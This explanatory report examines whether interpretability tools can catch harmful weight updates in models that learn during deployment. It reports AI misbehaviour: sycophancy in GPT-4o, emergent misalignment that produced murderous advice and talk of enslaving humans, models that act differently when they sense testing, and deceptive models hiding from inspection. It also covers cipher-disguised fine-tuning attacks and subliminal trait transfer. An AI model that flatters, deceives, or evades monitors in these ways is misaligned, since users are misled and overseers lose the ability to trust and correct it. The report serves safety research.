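# Can interpretability detect harmful updates while a model is still learning?

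## What happens when a model learns while it is in use?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a reply. The reply depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights a little after each batch to bring the outputs closer to the wanted ones. For most models, the developer then tests and releases the weights, which stay the same until the next version comes out. In online learning, the weights keep changing as the model trains on data that arrives while people are using it.

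A safety test covers the weights that the testers ran, so each later update makes the result a little more out of date. Interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model represent, might help. If overseers could tell what a model had learned by examining an update, or the model's inner workings just after it, they would not have to wait for the model to behave badly. Whether they can do this depends first on what an update consists of.

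### One update, step by step

An example arrives, say a user's request together with the reply that the model should have given. The training program runs the model on the request and compares the output with the wanted reply. A formula, the loss, turns the gap into a single number, and lower is better. In language models the loss usually measures how little probability the model gave to the right words. The program then works backwards through the model to get the gradient, which holds one number per weight and tells how the loss would change if that weight were nudged. Last comes the optimizer, the part of the program that changes the weights. In its plainest form it follows this rule:

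w(t+1) = w(t) − η·g(t)

Here w(t) is the list of weights before the update, g(t) is the gradient at those weights, and η (eta), the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the step size. The minus sign is needed because the gradient points towards higher loss. In practice, most optimizers also rescale the gradient, so the change they apply is not a simple multiple of it.

A toy model with two weights shows the arithmetic. It gives every request a score and complies when the score is above zero. The first weight counts if the user claims to be a security professional, the second if the request is for attack code, and the score is the sum of whichever weights count. The weights start at (0.5, −0.3). A professional asks for attack code, the score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the model complies. The user is pleased, so the training program treats 1 as the score the model should have given.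 With half the squared error as the loss, the loss is ½·(0.2 − 1)² = 0.32 and the gradient is (−0.8, −0.8). With η = 0.25 the update is:

(0.5, −0.3) − 0.25·(−0.8, −0.8) = (0.7, −0.1)

The same request now scores 0.6 and the loss has fallen to 0.08, so the update worked as measured by the loss. But it also raised the score of a request that the example did not cover, one for attack code from someone who makes no claim, from −0.3 to −0.1. The model still refuses that request. Two more updates on the same example move the weights to (0.8, 0.0) and then to (0.85, 0.05), after which the model writes attack code for anybody, even though no example in the stream showed it doing so.

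In a real model, nobody can tell what an update changed by looking at the weights like this, because the weights have no labels. Each behaviour depends on very many weights, which also affect many other behaviours. Updates also tend to average the gradient over a batch of examples, which mixes what the model learns from one user with what it learns from thousands of others. Live use seldom provides a correct reply to compare with the model's own. Without one, developers turn the user's reaction into a reward and compute a gradient that makes rewarded outputs more likely, which is called reinforcement learning. The update rule stays the same, but the example no longer shows explicitly what the model is being taught.

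### Four things that people call learning

The word "learns" has at least four senses when people apply it to a chatbot, and only some of them involve changing the model's weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts continual learning into three levels according to where the lasting change occurs. The scheme does not cover periodic retraining.

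| Kind of learning | What changes | How long it lasts | Level in Pacchiardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | The text that the model has in view | Until the session ends | CL1, in-context |
| Stored notes or memories | Files or a database outside the model | Across sessions, until someone deletes them | CL2, storage-based |
| Weight updates from live use | The weights | Across all later sessions | CL3, parameter-based |
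| Periodic retraining | The weights, in a separate run by the developer | Until the next version | Not counted |

A single system can combine the levels. A coding assistant may follow the current conversation, keep a file of notes on the project and, in principle, adjust its weights. In all three cases, the reply depends on the system's history as well as on the question, so the same question can get a different answer next month. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases and a user's one-off fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), because neither is a continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience.

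The levels differ greatly in how easily people can inspect and undo what the model has learned. A stored note is usually text, so an overseer can read it and delete a bad line. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), removing a harmful pattern from the weights would require editing the parameters themselves, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. A developer can go back to an older checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, but that also discards everything useful the model has learned since. At CL2 and CL3, one shared model can learn from all users, or each user can have a separate model, which multiplies the number of models that somebody has to monitor.

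### How far has weight-based learning come?

Continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing after release, has not spread very far among the large general-purpose models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged in January 2026 that it had not arrived at scale for frontier models. In the spring, Pacchiardi and colleagues still described weight changes after release as a matter of research, in contrast to in-context learning and memory features, which are in wide use. The releases of November 2026 offer indirect evidence of the same. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released their new flagships as separate versions; one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, appeared on 9 November with a knowledge cutoff in June. Separate versions suggest that weights stay fixed between releases but don't prove it, and developers disclose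 little about how often they change a model that is already on the market. In the same month Zhang (2026), chief executive of the firm Boltzbit, complained in an opinion piece, *AI needs to start learning on the job*, that today's static models still cannot learn this way.

Narrower products have gone further. The clearest case is Composer, the coding model made by the code-editor company Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop that gathers users' reactions, turns them into rewards, updates all the model's weights, tests the result and deploys it, as often as every five hours. The loop for Cursor's autocomplete model is faster, taking at most two hours to deploy a new checkpoint and collect the data for the next update. The start-up Trajectory sells a similar but slower service to other firms. It retrains openly available models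 on feedback from its customers' users, and its clients include the legal-software company Harvey, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*.

This report counts Composer's five-hour loop as online learning because the model's weights change repeatedly on data from the people who use it. The loop could also be called very fast retraining, since each new checkpoint is in a sense a release. Unlike a model that changes after every conversation, Composer learns in large batches, and the developer has a short time between computing the new weights and serving them.

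The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November 2026 paper, not yet peer reviewed, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, with the training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. This was a laboratory experiment, and nobody was using the model at the time. Such an edit produces no training gradient, so an overseer who had planned to read gradients would find only the changed weights.

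### The tools for looking inside

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. The model works in layers, and for each fragment of text, each layer passes a list of perhaps several thousand numbers to the next. The model computes its activations afresh each time, using weights that persist between inputs. An update changes those weights, so the same input can then produce different activations, and that difference is one trace of what the model has learned.

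A list of activations is a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space. To find a direction for harmful requests, for example, they average the activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. To score how strongly the concept is present in a new activation vector h, they multiply h by the direction v, entry by entry, and add up the products, which gives v·h. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait such as flattery. Researchers find it by contrasting responses that show the trait with responses that don't.

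A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from a model's activations. Researchers train it on activations labeled harmful or harmless, and the simplest probe learns a weighted sum that separates the two groups. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a set of slides from February 2026, Chan lists probes among the methods that might still work for continually learning models, since they perform about as well as classifiers built from whole language models with a fraction of the compute. She adds that nobody had yet applied the methods on her list to continual learning, and that they are probably not sufficient.

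An overseer who uses a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder reduces the need to do so. It is a second, separately trained network that approximates an activation vector h as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands: h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction and nearly all the f's are zero for any one input. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongly active and label it, for example as "insecure code". The labels are interpretations and can be wrong, and the sum never reproduces h exactly, so the features leave out some of what the model computes.

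LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters also belong in this group, although they are a way of training. The trainer leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8, whose thin matrices are 8 numbers wide, holds 65,536. This saves memory and keeps everything the model learned in that training in one small object, which an overseer can study or remove. Chan counts adapters among the incomplete solutions to continual learning because they are mostly used for a single round of training and do not accumulate.

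### What makes an update harmful?

An update can teach harm directly if its training examples show a model writing malware or deceiving a customer. The model may also learn much broader misbehaviour than the examples contain. In ordinary fine-tuning experiments that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite, training on specific bad behaviours made models misbehave in broader contexts, an effect called emergent misalignment.

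Learning during use can also weaken a safeguard, even though the examples may look innocent. A model's learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it knows. Chan quotes a finding that fine-tuning on "benign and commonly used datasets" can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. That result, too, comes from ordinary fine-tuning. For live learning, there is so far mostly a hypothetical scenario from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, about a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Users push back when the assistant refuses, most of them turn out to have good reasons, and it gradually refuses less.

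An update can also be one small step in a harmful drift. Each of the three updates to the toy model above looks minor, and only their combined effect lets anyone get attack code. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could cause such a drift deliberately, for instance through a series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons that gradually shifts what the model will refuse. Ordinary use could have the same result without an attacker. A monitor that checks each update separately might classify every one correctly and still miss the harm.

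The last case is an update that teaches the model a behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, such as a particular phrase in the prompt, a date, or the absence of any sign of testing. Security researchers call this a backdoor when a person plants it, but a model can also learn such behaviour without anyone intending it. The imaginary assistant might learn that formal, systematic questions tend to come from evaluators, and be more careful with them than with its everyday users.

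These cases overlap, and in all of them, whether an update is harmful depends on what the model is for. Knowledge of how to exploit software flaws is useful to a firm that defends networks but dangerous in a public chatbot. Even if overseers could see exactly what a model had learned from an update, they would still have to decide whether it was allowed to learn that.

### What counts as "in time"?

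The strictest standard is to catch a harmful update before it is applied. At that point the training program has the examples and the gradient but has not yet changed the weights, so the overseer can drop the update and lose only what the model would have learned from it. A weaker standard lets the weights change but requires a warning before the harm shows in behavioural tests, which judge a model only by its outputs on chosen prompts. Under this standard, internal measurements add little unless they detect the harm earlier than a good set of test prompts would. A third, more practical standard requires the warning to come before the changed model reaches users, whether or not a behavioural test would have found the problem by then.

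A method that meets the strictest standard also meets the other two, but a method can meet either of those without meeting the other. If a developer holds back each new checkpoint for an hour of testing, an internal check can find the harm after the tests do and still protect users, provided it does so before release. If every update goes live at once, a check can find the harm a week before the behavioural tests and still be too late for people who have already used the updated model. The only way to protect users in such a system is to stop the update before it is applied. Dormant behaviour makes the second standard look easier to meet than it is, because tests that never trigger the condition will never show the harm, and any internal warning then counts as early.

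## Why inspect the updates and not only the model's behaviour?

A behavioural test measures what people care about, and reading its result doesn't require interpreting a vector. But it covers only the prompts someone thought to write. Researchers were arguing for a closer look at training several years before Cursor built its five-hour loop for Composer, although they meant ordinary training.

### Where the idea came from

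The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) that developers who can't see how training changes a model's internal structure have to get that structure right at the first attempt, and he doubted that they could. His essay arranges eight interpretability problems roughly by difficulty. Several concern what he called training process transparency, which means understanding when and why a model acquires a feature. Even the easiest of these would require researchers to explain most of the important gradient steps and trace them back to the data or the loss. His main example of progress was a finding by Olsson and colleagues that language models abruptly acquire a small pattern-completing mechanism during training. If "A B" has appeared earlier in a text and A comes up again, the mechanism predicts B.

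Hubinger worried mainly about a deceptive model, one that understands it is in training and behaves as its trainers want. Such a model might behave well until it met a very unusual situation that testers would find hard to simulate. Inspecting the finished model might fail too, because the model could avoid thinking about deception most of the time. He suspected that the only real chance of catching such a model was to follow the training closely enough to see it planning how to evade inspection. He added that tools that work only on honest models are of little use by themselves, because nobody can tell from their readings whether the model is honest.

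Roger Dearnaley proposed a more concrete procedure in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* (2023). Language models learn how people lie from the text they are first trained on. Dearnaley reasoned that a model that becomes deceitful during later fine-tuning has probably reused this ability, since that is much easier than learning a new one. He therefore suggested that researchers find the parts of the original model that are active when it imitates liars but not when it imitates honest people. During fine-tuning, they would save snapshots at unpredictable times and measure how active those parts are on a large set of test questions. If the model is learning to be an honest assistant, the activity should fall, except where a user asks it to play a liar or discuss lying.

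If the activity rises instead, Dearnaley advised abandoning the run, rethinking the training and starting again. He warned against using the reading to edit the model, because that might only train it to deceive in ways the tools wouldn't recognise. His post includes no experiment, and starting again suits a single fine-tuning run better than a model in use, which would lose everything else it had learned.

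Both proposals deal with training that ends before release. In a short research note from January 2026, *What does a gradient feel like?*, Africa (2026) proposes an experiment in which a model learns to describe gradients in words. One of his motives is that a model might learn something bad during online learning. He also explains why a gradient is worth reading even when a weight difference is available. The weight difference accumulates over perhaps thousands of steps, so it shows an overseer only what has already changed. A gradient describes a change that is still under way, and someone who could read it might stop the change before it became permanent. However, the note gives online learning only one sentence, and its other motives concern AI welfare and models that might manipulate their own training.

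### The last-mover advantage

Today, a model's weights stay fixed after the safety tests, so safety work is the last thing to shape them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), by researchers at the group Aether, calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning removes it. A model that learns in use is trained further after the safety work, to do well at whatever job somebody has given it. The researchers compare this to how work can change people. For example, staff paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulating others. A developer can choose its own training tasks carefully but not what happens on the job.

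Learning during deployment weakens pre-release evaluation. Auditors can now use automated tools such as Petri to put a model through thousands of scenarios, and the results apply to the model people will use. Once a model has months of experience, auditors must either reproduce that experience or test without it and hope the results carry over. They could invent the right number of memories, at some expense, but it would be harder to imitate how later memories follow from earlier ones. Auditors could also test saved copies at regular intervals during deployment, though the Aether researchers expect this to take a lot of resources.

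Filtering the training data loses much of its value for a similar reason. Developers can keep dangerous material out of the text a model first learns from, and the essay cites O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who found this to be the strongest current defence against people who fine-tune a model for harmful purposes. A model with fixed weights can absorb only a limited amount of the missing material during a conversation, but one that keeps learning could eventually absorb all of it. Developers can also filter the incoming examples, but an attacker can supply them one at a time, whereas today's fine-tuning services receive the whole dataset at once.

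How much of the advantage disappears depends on how far the model can drift from the version the auditors tested, so limiting that drift keeps the old results informative for longer. The developer can also regain the last move, and the essay suggests doing so with a little extra character training before each daily redeployment. Cursor keeps the last move by testing each version of Composer before serving it, but has only hours to do so.

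The argument is about systems that mostly don't exist yet. It gives a good reason to check a model again after it has learned something, but it doesn't settle whether that check should be another behavioural test or an inspection of the model's internals.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, at the time the main model in ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Although this was periodic retraining rather than online learning, the case is relevant because part of the training signal came from users' reactions, as it would in a system that learns from live use.

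According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier company statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In 2023, Dearnaley had described a similar hypothetical case in which raters' scores slightly favoured subtle flattery.

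The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, yet no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and decided to release the model.

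The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for up to five days. A loop as fast as Composer's could have produced about fourteen more updates between that Thursday and that Sunday, each building on the last.

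The case gives some support to inspecting updates. Someone who checked each change separately, by any method, could have approved them all and missed their combined effect. But a simple test for sycophancy might well have caught the problem, and OpenAI responded by adding one to its release process. A persona vector for flattery would also have required foresight, and anyone who thought to build one could have written a test instead. A tool that could describe a change without anyone specifying what to look for would have had a clearer advantage. OpenAI does not mention measuring the model's internals in its account, so nobody outside the company knows what such a measurement would have shown.

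### Emergent misalignment

In the GPT-4o case, testers could have written the missing test if they had thought of it. It is harder to see how anyone would have anticipated what Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI found in early 2025. Their finding also came from ordinary fine-tuning, not learning in deployment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that they found it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. In an earlier experiment, they had trained models to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The models then described their approach as "bold", although words like "risk" never appeared in the training data.

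Next, the team collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on these examples. When they asked the resulting model to rate itself out of 100, it gave 15 for the security of its code and 40 for its alignment, which is roughly how well its goals fit with human ones. The team found this odd enough to investigate.

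"Emergent Misalignment" reports that a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code refused to give a napalm recipe but gave harmful answers to innocent questions. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while GPT-4o without the fine-tuning almost never did. Researchers at Imperial College London later trained models on bad medical or financial advice and got malicious answers 40% of the time.

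The same insecure code taught models different things depending on what the user had asked for. Evans, in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk from 2025, reports two controls. In one, models trained on secure code showed no misalignment. In the other, the team kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code and gave a reason. These models showed basically no misalignment either, at least on the questions the team used at the time.

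Someone who read all 6,000 examples beforehand would have found a lot of flawed code and reasonably predicted a model that writes flawed code. None of the examples mentioned poisoning husbands or enslaving people. Evans's tentative explanation is that a malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to slip a vulnerability into a beginner's program, so each training step makes the assistant a little more malicious in general. The model could have fit the examples by becoming malicious only when writing code, but there were no examples of good behaviour in other situations to stop the change from spreading. If Evans is right, the result depended on associations the model already had, which no reader could have found in the new data. This is a strong argument for inspecting the model or the update as well as the examples.

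This result is weaker as an argument against data filters, because a filter can work without predicting anything. A developer with a strict rule against insecure code would have thrown out these examples and never seen the effect. Such a rule would not have covered another of the team's datasets, made up of number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil. The sequences contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the dataset left out the instruction to be evil. Models trained on it also showed misalignment when the team asked questions in a format similar to the training data.

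### Would frequent behavioural tests be enough?

Evans's talk also contains good evidence in favour of behavioural tests. In the insecure-code runs, misaligned answers gradually became more common, and the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models was visible very early in training. A developer who asked the model the same few questions after every update would have had a warning long before training ended, though measurements inside the model might give one sooner.

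The main reason is that a model can pass behavioural tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed this in further fine-tuning experiments in *Conditional misalignment*. In one, they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as would probably happen in practice. They then asked the usual questions both plainly and with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as Python code. The Python format was a cue because it resembled the coding examples. In other experiments, the cue was a mention of fishing or the sea, or a note that the answer was for a class.

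| Training data in Dubiński and colleagues | Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| Insecure code that the user asks for, with a reason | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
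| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The result in the fourth row corrects the earlier research. It comes from the same training data as the control that looked harmless in 2025. That control looked harmless partly because nobody had tested GPT-4.1 with the right cue. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, stayed at 0.3% even with the cue. The last row is more reassuring, since a large amount of harmless training after the bad examples left very little misbehaviour to find.

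Dubiński and colleagues could find all of this with behavioural tests because they knew what was in the training data and could write prompts that resembled it. A developer whose model learns from thousands of users would have to guess which detail of those conversations the model had come to associate with bad behaviour. Inspection doesn't automatically solve this. Activations depend on the input, so a probe that runs only on questions without that detail may find as little as the behavioural test does. Gradients have an advantage because the training program computes them from the training example itself, which contains the detail. Weight differences have one too, because they don't depend on any test prompt. It is a separate question whether anyone can interpret gradients or weight differences well enough to benefit from this.

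Tests are also hard to score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), which concerns ordinary fine-tuning as well, points out that the misalignment rate depends on the choice of judge and on the threshold for counting an answer as bad, and that misalignment can be hard to tell from a general loss of ability. Two models with the same rate on the usual eight questions can still misbehave in quite different ways. The paper replaces the single rate with separate scores for eight kinds of behaviour, measured on 3,202 test items. Developers who rely on frequent testing should use similar scores, though these make every round of testing larger.

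### Could the model keep readable notes instead?

If a model stored what it learned as text and its weights never changed, there would be no weight updates to inspect. The Aether researchers generally prefer this kind of learning. An overseer could read and delete the model's notes, and could filter what the model had retained rather than only the examples it was shown. The researchers think it plausible that readable methods like this will be good enough to automate most white-collar jobs. If so, avoiding weight updates would be much easier than learning to interpret them.

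Notes carry their own risks. An agent that keeps everything it has learned in a few files can easily copy itself without anyone stealing the weights. Reading a note also doesn't necessarily tell an overseer what the model will do with it, since the 6,000 coding examples were readable too. But an overseer who suspects a note can delete it and rerun the same test to see what difference it made, which is much harder with an old weight update.

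The more serious objection is that notes may not be enough. The essay quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system that invented new fields of knowledge, and then further fields that built on those, could not keep all of it in its context window and would have to change its weights. Byrnes doubts that language models can learn this way, so his argument does not rule out notes for ordinary office work. The Aether researchers think the hardest tasks, such as mathematics or cancer research, might still require weight updates with no fixed limit. They expect open-source developers to release models that learn this way once continual learning is common, which could push companies to follow if those models are much more capable.

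## Can the incoming examples show what the model is about to learn?

A developer who trains on live data can inspect the new examples before they change the weights. Reading the text is not enough, because what the model learns also seems to depend on associations it already has, as in the insecure-code experiments. An overseer can detect some of these associations by recording the activations as each example runs through the model, a step that training already requires. If the activations suggest that the model would learn something harmful from an example, the developer can drop it before training on it.

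The experiments in this section all concern ordinary fine-tuning or preference training on a fixed dataset, not models that learn in deployment.

### Scoring examples for a known trait

The simplest approach is to choose a trait and measure how strongly each new example expresses it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this kind of work in 2025. According to *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), their method automatically extracts directions for character traits and links shifts in activations to the behaviour changes that training causes.

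Like the direction for harmful requests described earlier, a persona vector for flattery is the difference between two averages, here over flattering and neutral answers to similar prompts:

v = mean(h, flattering answers) − mean(h, neutral answers)

A researcher also has to choose which layer of the model to read. *Survive at All Costs* (2026), which applies persona vectors to models under threat of shutdown, compared several layers and found that layer 20 best separated different kinds of response, though neighbouring layers gave similar results.

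To score new text, the overseer projects the text's activations h onto the vector v by computing h·v and dividing by the length of v. The raw score can mislead because some prompts call for warm or flattering language whatever the model is like. A better measure is the average score of the answers in the training data minus the average score of the answers the model would give to the same prompts without further training. This difference estimates how far the examples would pull the model towards the trait.

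For example, suppose each activation consists of only two numbers, and flattering answers average (4, 5) while neutral ones average (1, 1). The vector is the difference, (3, 4), with length 5. If the answers in a new batch average (3, 4), their score is (3·3 + 4·4)/5 = 5.0. If the model's own answers average (2, 2), they score 2.8. The gap of 2.2 suggests that the batch is more flattering than the model, but it doesn't by itself measure how often the trained model will flatter people. After training, the overseer can check whether the model moved as the batch suggested. To do this, the overseer runs a fixed set of prompts through the old and new models and projects the change in activations onto the same vector.

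Scoring examples in this way has some theoretical basis. Influence functions, an older method that needs much more compute, estimate how a training example changes a model's behaviour. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) adapted them in *Concept Influence* to estimate an example's effect on a direction inside the model, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature. They showed that simple scores from a probe roughly approximate this estimate. In tests on emergent misalignment and on real post-training data, the simple scores performed about as well as influence functions and ran more than ten times faster. This makes it more plausible that an overseer could score every example in a live stream, though only for traits that somebody has thought to look for.

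### Finding traits that nobody named

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to find out what a dataset would teach a model without deciding beforehand which traits to look for. They worked with preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Training on such pairs makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones. The data doesn't record why an answer was chosen, so the model may learn to flatter or to use more bold text because the chosen answers do so more often than the rejected ones.

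The researchers ran the answers through Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, and used a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations into features. They grouped features that tend to be active together, because single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour. For each pair of answers, they then measured how much more active each group was in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. Long answers activate more features of every kind, so they also subtracted a baseline:

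Δ = (average difference within one part of the data) − (average difference in the rest)

For instance, if Δ is large and positive for refusals in a set of harmless medical questions, the model will probably learn to refuse such questions. The pipeline ranks these hypotheses, another language model writes a short description of each group, and a person checks the descriptions against the examples.

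The team tested the method on Dolci, a public dataset used to train the Olmo models. They predicted which groups of features would change, trained the model, and compared its answers before and after. When they searched the whole dataset for places where a given kind of answer was favoured, the predictions fitted the observed changes with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. When they started from a particular kind of prompt, R² was 0.58. The researchers think this figure was lower because each group of prompts often makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

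Those figures are less conclusive than they look, because the same features supplied both the prediction and the measurement, and the test prompts came from Dolci. A high R² shows that the features changed as predicted, but not that their descriptions were correct. The behavioural results are more persuasive. The features indicated that some pairs in Dolci favoured compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model was less robust on standard safety tests. The method also found examples that encouraged questionable fan fiction, flattery in answers to physics questions, recognition of well-known test questions, and links to resources on sensitive topics. All four behaviours increased after training, and nearly all the links the team inspected were invented.

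In a separate test, the researchers altered 5% of the data to insert traits such as overconfidence, formality and a habit of bringing up goblins. In the goblin case, half of the answers on one set of test questions mentioned goblins. The researchers then tried to suppress each trait during training, for example by subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, and this usually worked. However, they already knew which traits they had inserted, so the test doesn't measure how well they could discover an unknown one. A test in which one team hid a trait and another looked for it would have been more relevant to live learning.

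Dolci's own problems were harder to remove. The best countermeasure reduced all four of the rarer behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. When the team filtered out examples of the questionable fan fiction, training still made the model somewhat more prone to writing it. They found many more such examples in data from an earlier stage of the Olmo training pipeline, and suggest that related examples in Dolci amplified what the model had already learned. An overseer who sees only the latest batch could miss the influence of earlier training data.

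### Harmful content that looks harmless

Some training data hides harmful material in text that looks innocent to people and ordinary filters. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests a probe on Llama 3.1 70B as a defense against such data. The probe read the activations of already fine-tuned models as they processed new prompts, so it monitored models in use rather than screening the dataset before training.

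The comparison covers seven kinds of disguised data and seven harmless fine-tuning datasets. Each figure is a monitor's worst result in that group:

| Monitor in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* | Lowest accuracy, disguised harmful prompts | Lowest accuracy, harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard moderation filter | 0% | 65.9% |
| A separate language model | 45.8% | 83.0% |
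| The fine-tuned model judging its own input | 87.4% | 86.0% |
| Probe on activations | 96.8% | 99.6% |

The probe reached 100% on four of the disguised datasets. It also did well on disguises missing from its training data, but only when that data included some other disguised examples. A probe trained only on plain harmful text detected much less. Nobody tested the probe against an attacker who knew about it and tried to avoid it.

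These results probably don't carry over directly to incoming examples. The model learns to understand the disguise during fine-tuning, so before that its activations may not represent the hidden meaning. Online learning might make the problem easier if the disguise takes many updates to learn. A probe could then miss the first batches but catch later ones, once the model had begun to understand the disguise. Catching only the later batches would fail the strictest standard for a timely warning, but it might still stop the attack before it worked.

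### Data that carries a trait without showing it

Cloud and colleagues described a harder case, subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave a model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls. This "teacher" then produced unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and the researchers filtered out anything that might refer to the trait. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the numbers, and it also came to prefer owls. Language models that examined the data could not identify the trait.

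*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes misalignment among the traits that a student can inherit in this way. It also summarises a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that explains why the content of the data matters so little. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, a single sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

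In practice the effect is uneven. Egan and colleagues reproduced it with eight new combinations of task and trait, using 10,000 examples per dataset. The tasks included listing names and summarizing news stories. With the summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. They also cite two studies in which the trait disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. One of them, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), attributes the effect to the use of LoRA adapters. If that is right, a system like Composer, which updates all its weights, may be less exposed. The question is not settled, partly because some of the original results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

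A model that learns in use could meet similar conditions. Companies often run a model with their own system prompt, which may give it a particular character. If a developer trained the model on the replies it gave under that prompt but left the prompt out, the prompted model would act as the teacher and the updated model as the student. Keeping the prompt in the training examples should reduce the risk that the updated model takes on that character permanently. Egan and colleagues list a similar precaution, called inoculation prompting, which adds to each example the instruction that caused the trait, so that the model is less likely to show the trait without the instruction.

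### Do the activations contain a trace?

Subliminal data is a hard test for inspecting activations, because the text itself contains nothing to find. Two experiments reached different answers.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the outcome of fine-tuning without doing it. They ran a dataset through the untrained model, averaged the activations at the last word of each example, and added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. If the dataset carried a hidden preference, the model should then express it. On Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, the method took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 for the actual training. The table shows how often the model named each favourite:

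| Hidden preference in Wang and colleagues | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts were close, the Reagan forecast was far too low, and the New York one was in the wrong direction. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added average and reported the one that gave the best result. A developer who hadn't yet trained the model wouldn't know which strength to choose, so their forecasts would probably be worse.

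In the New York case, the team checked the activations separately. Towards the end of each example, the probability of "New York City" computed from the activations was higher with the biased data than with ordinary data. The trace was therefore present, yet the trained model named New York far less often than before. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also lowered the rate, to 0.8%, so something in the training process apparently outweighed the bias, an effect that could not have been predicted from the examples alone.

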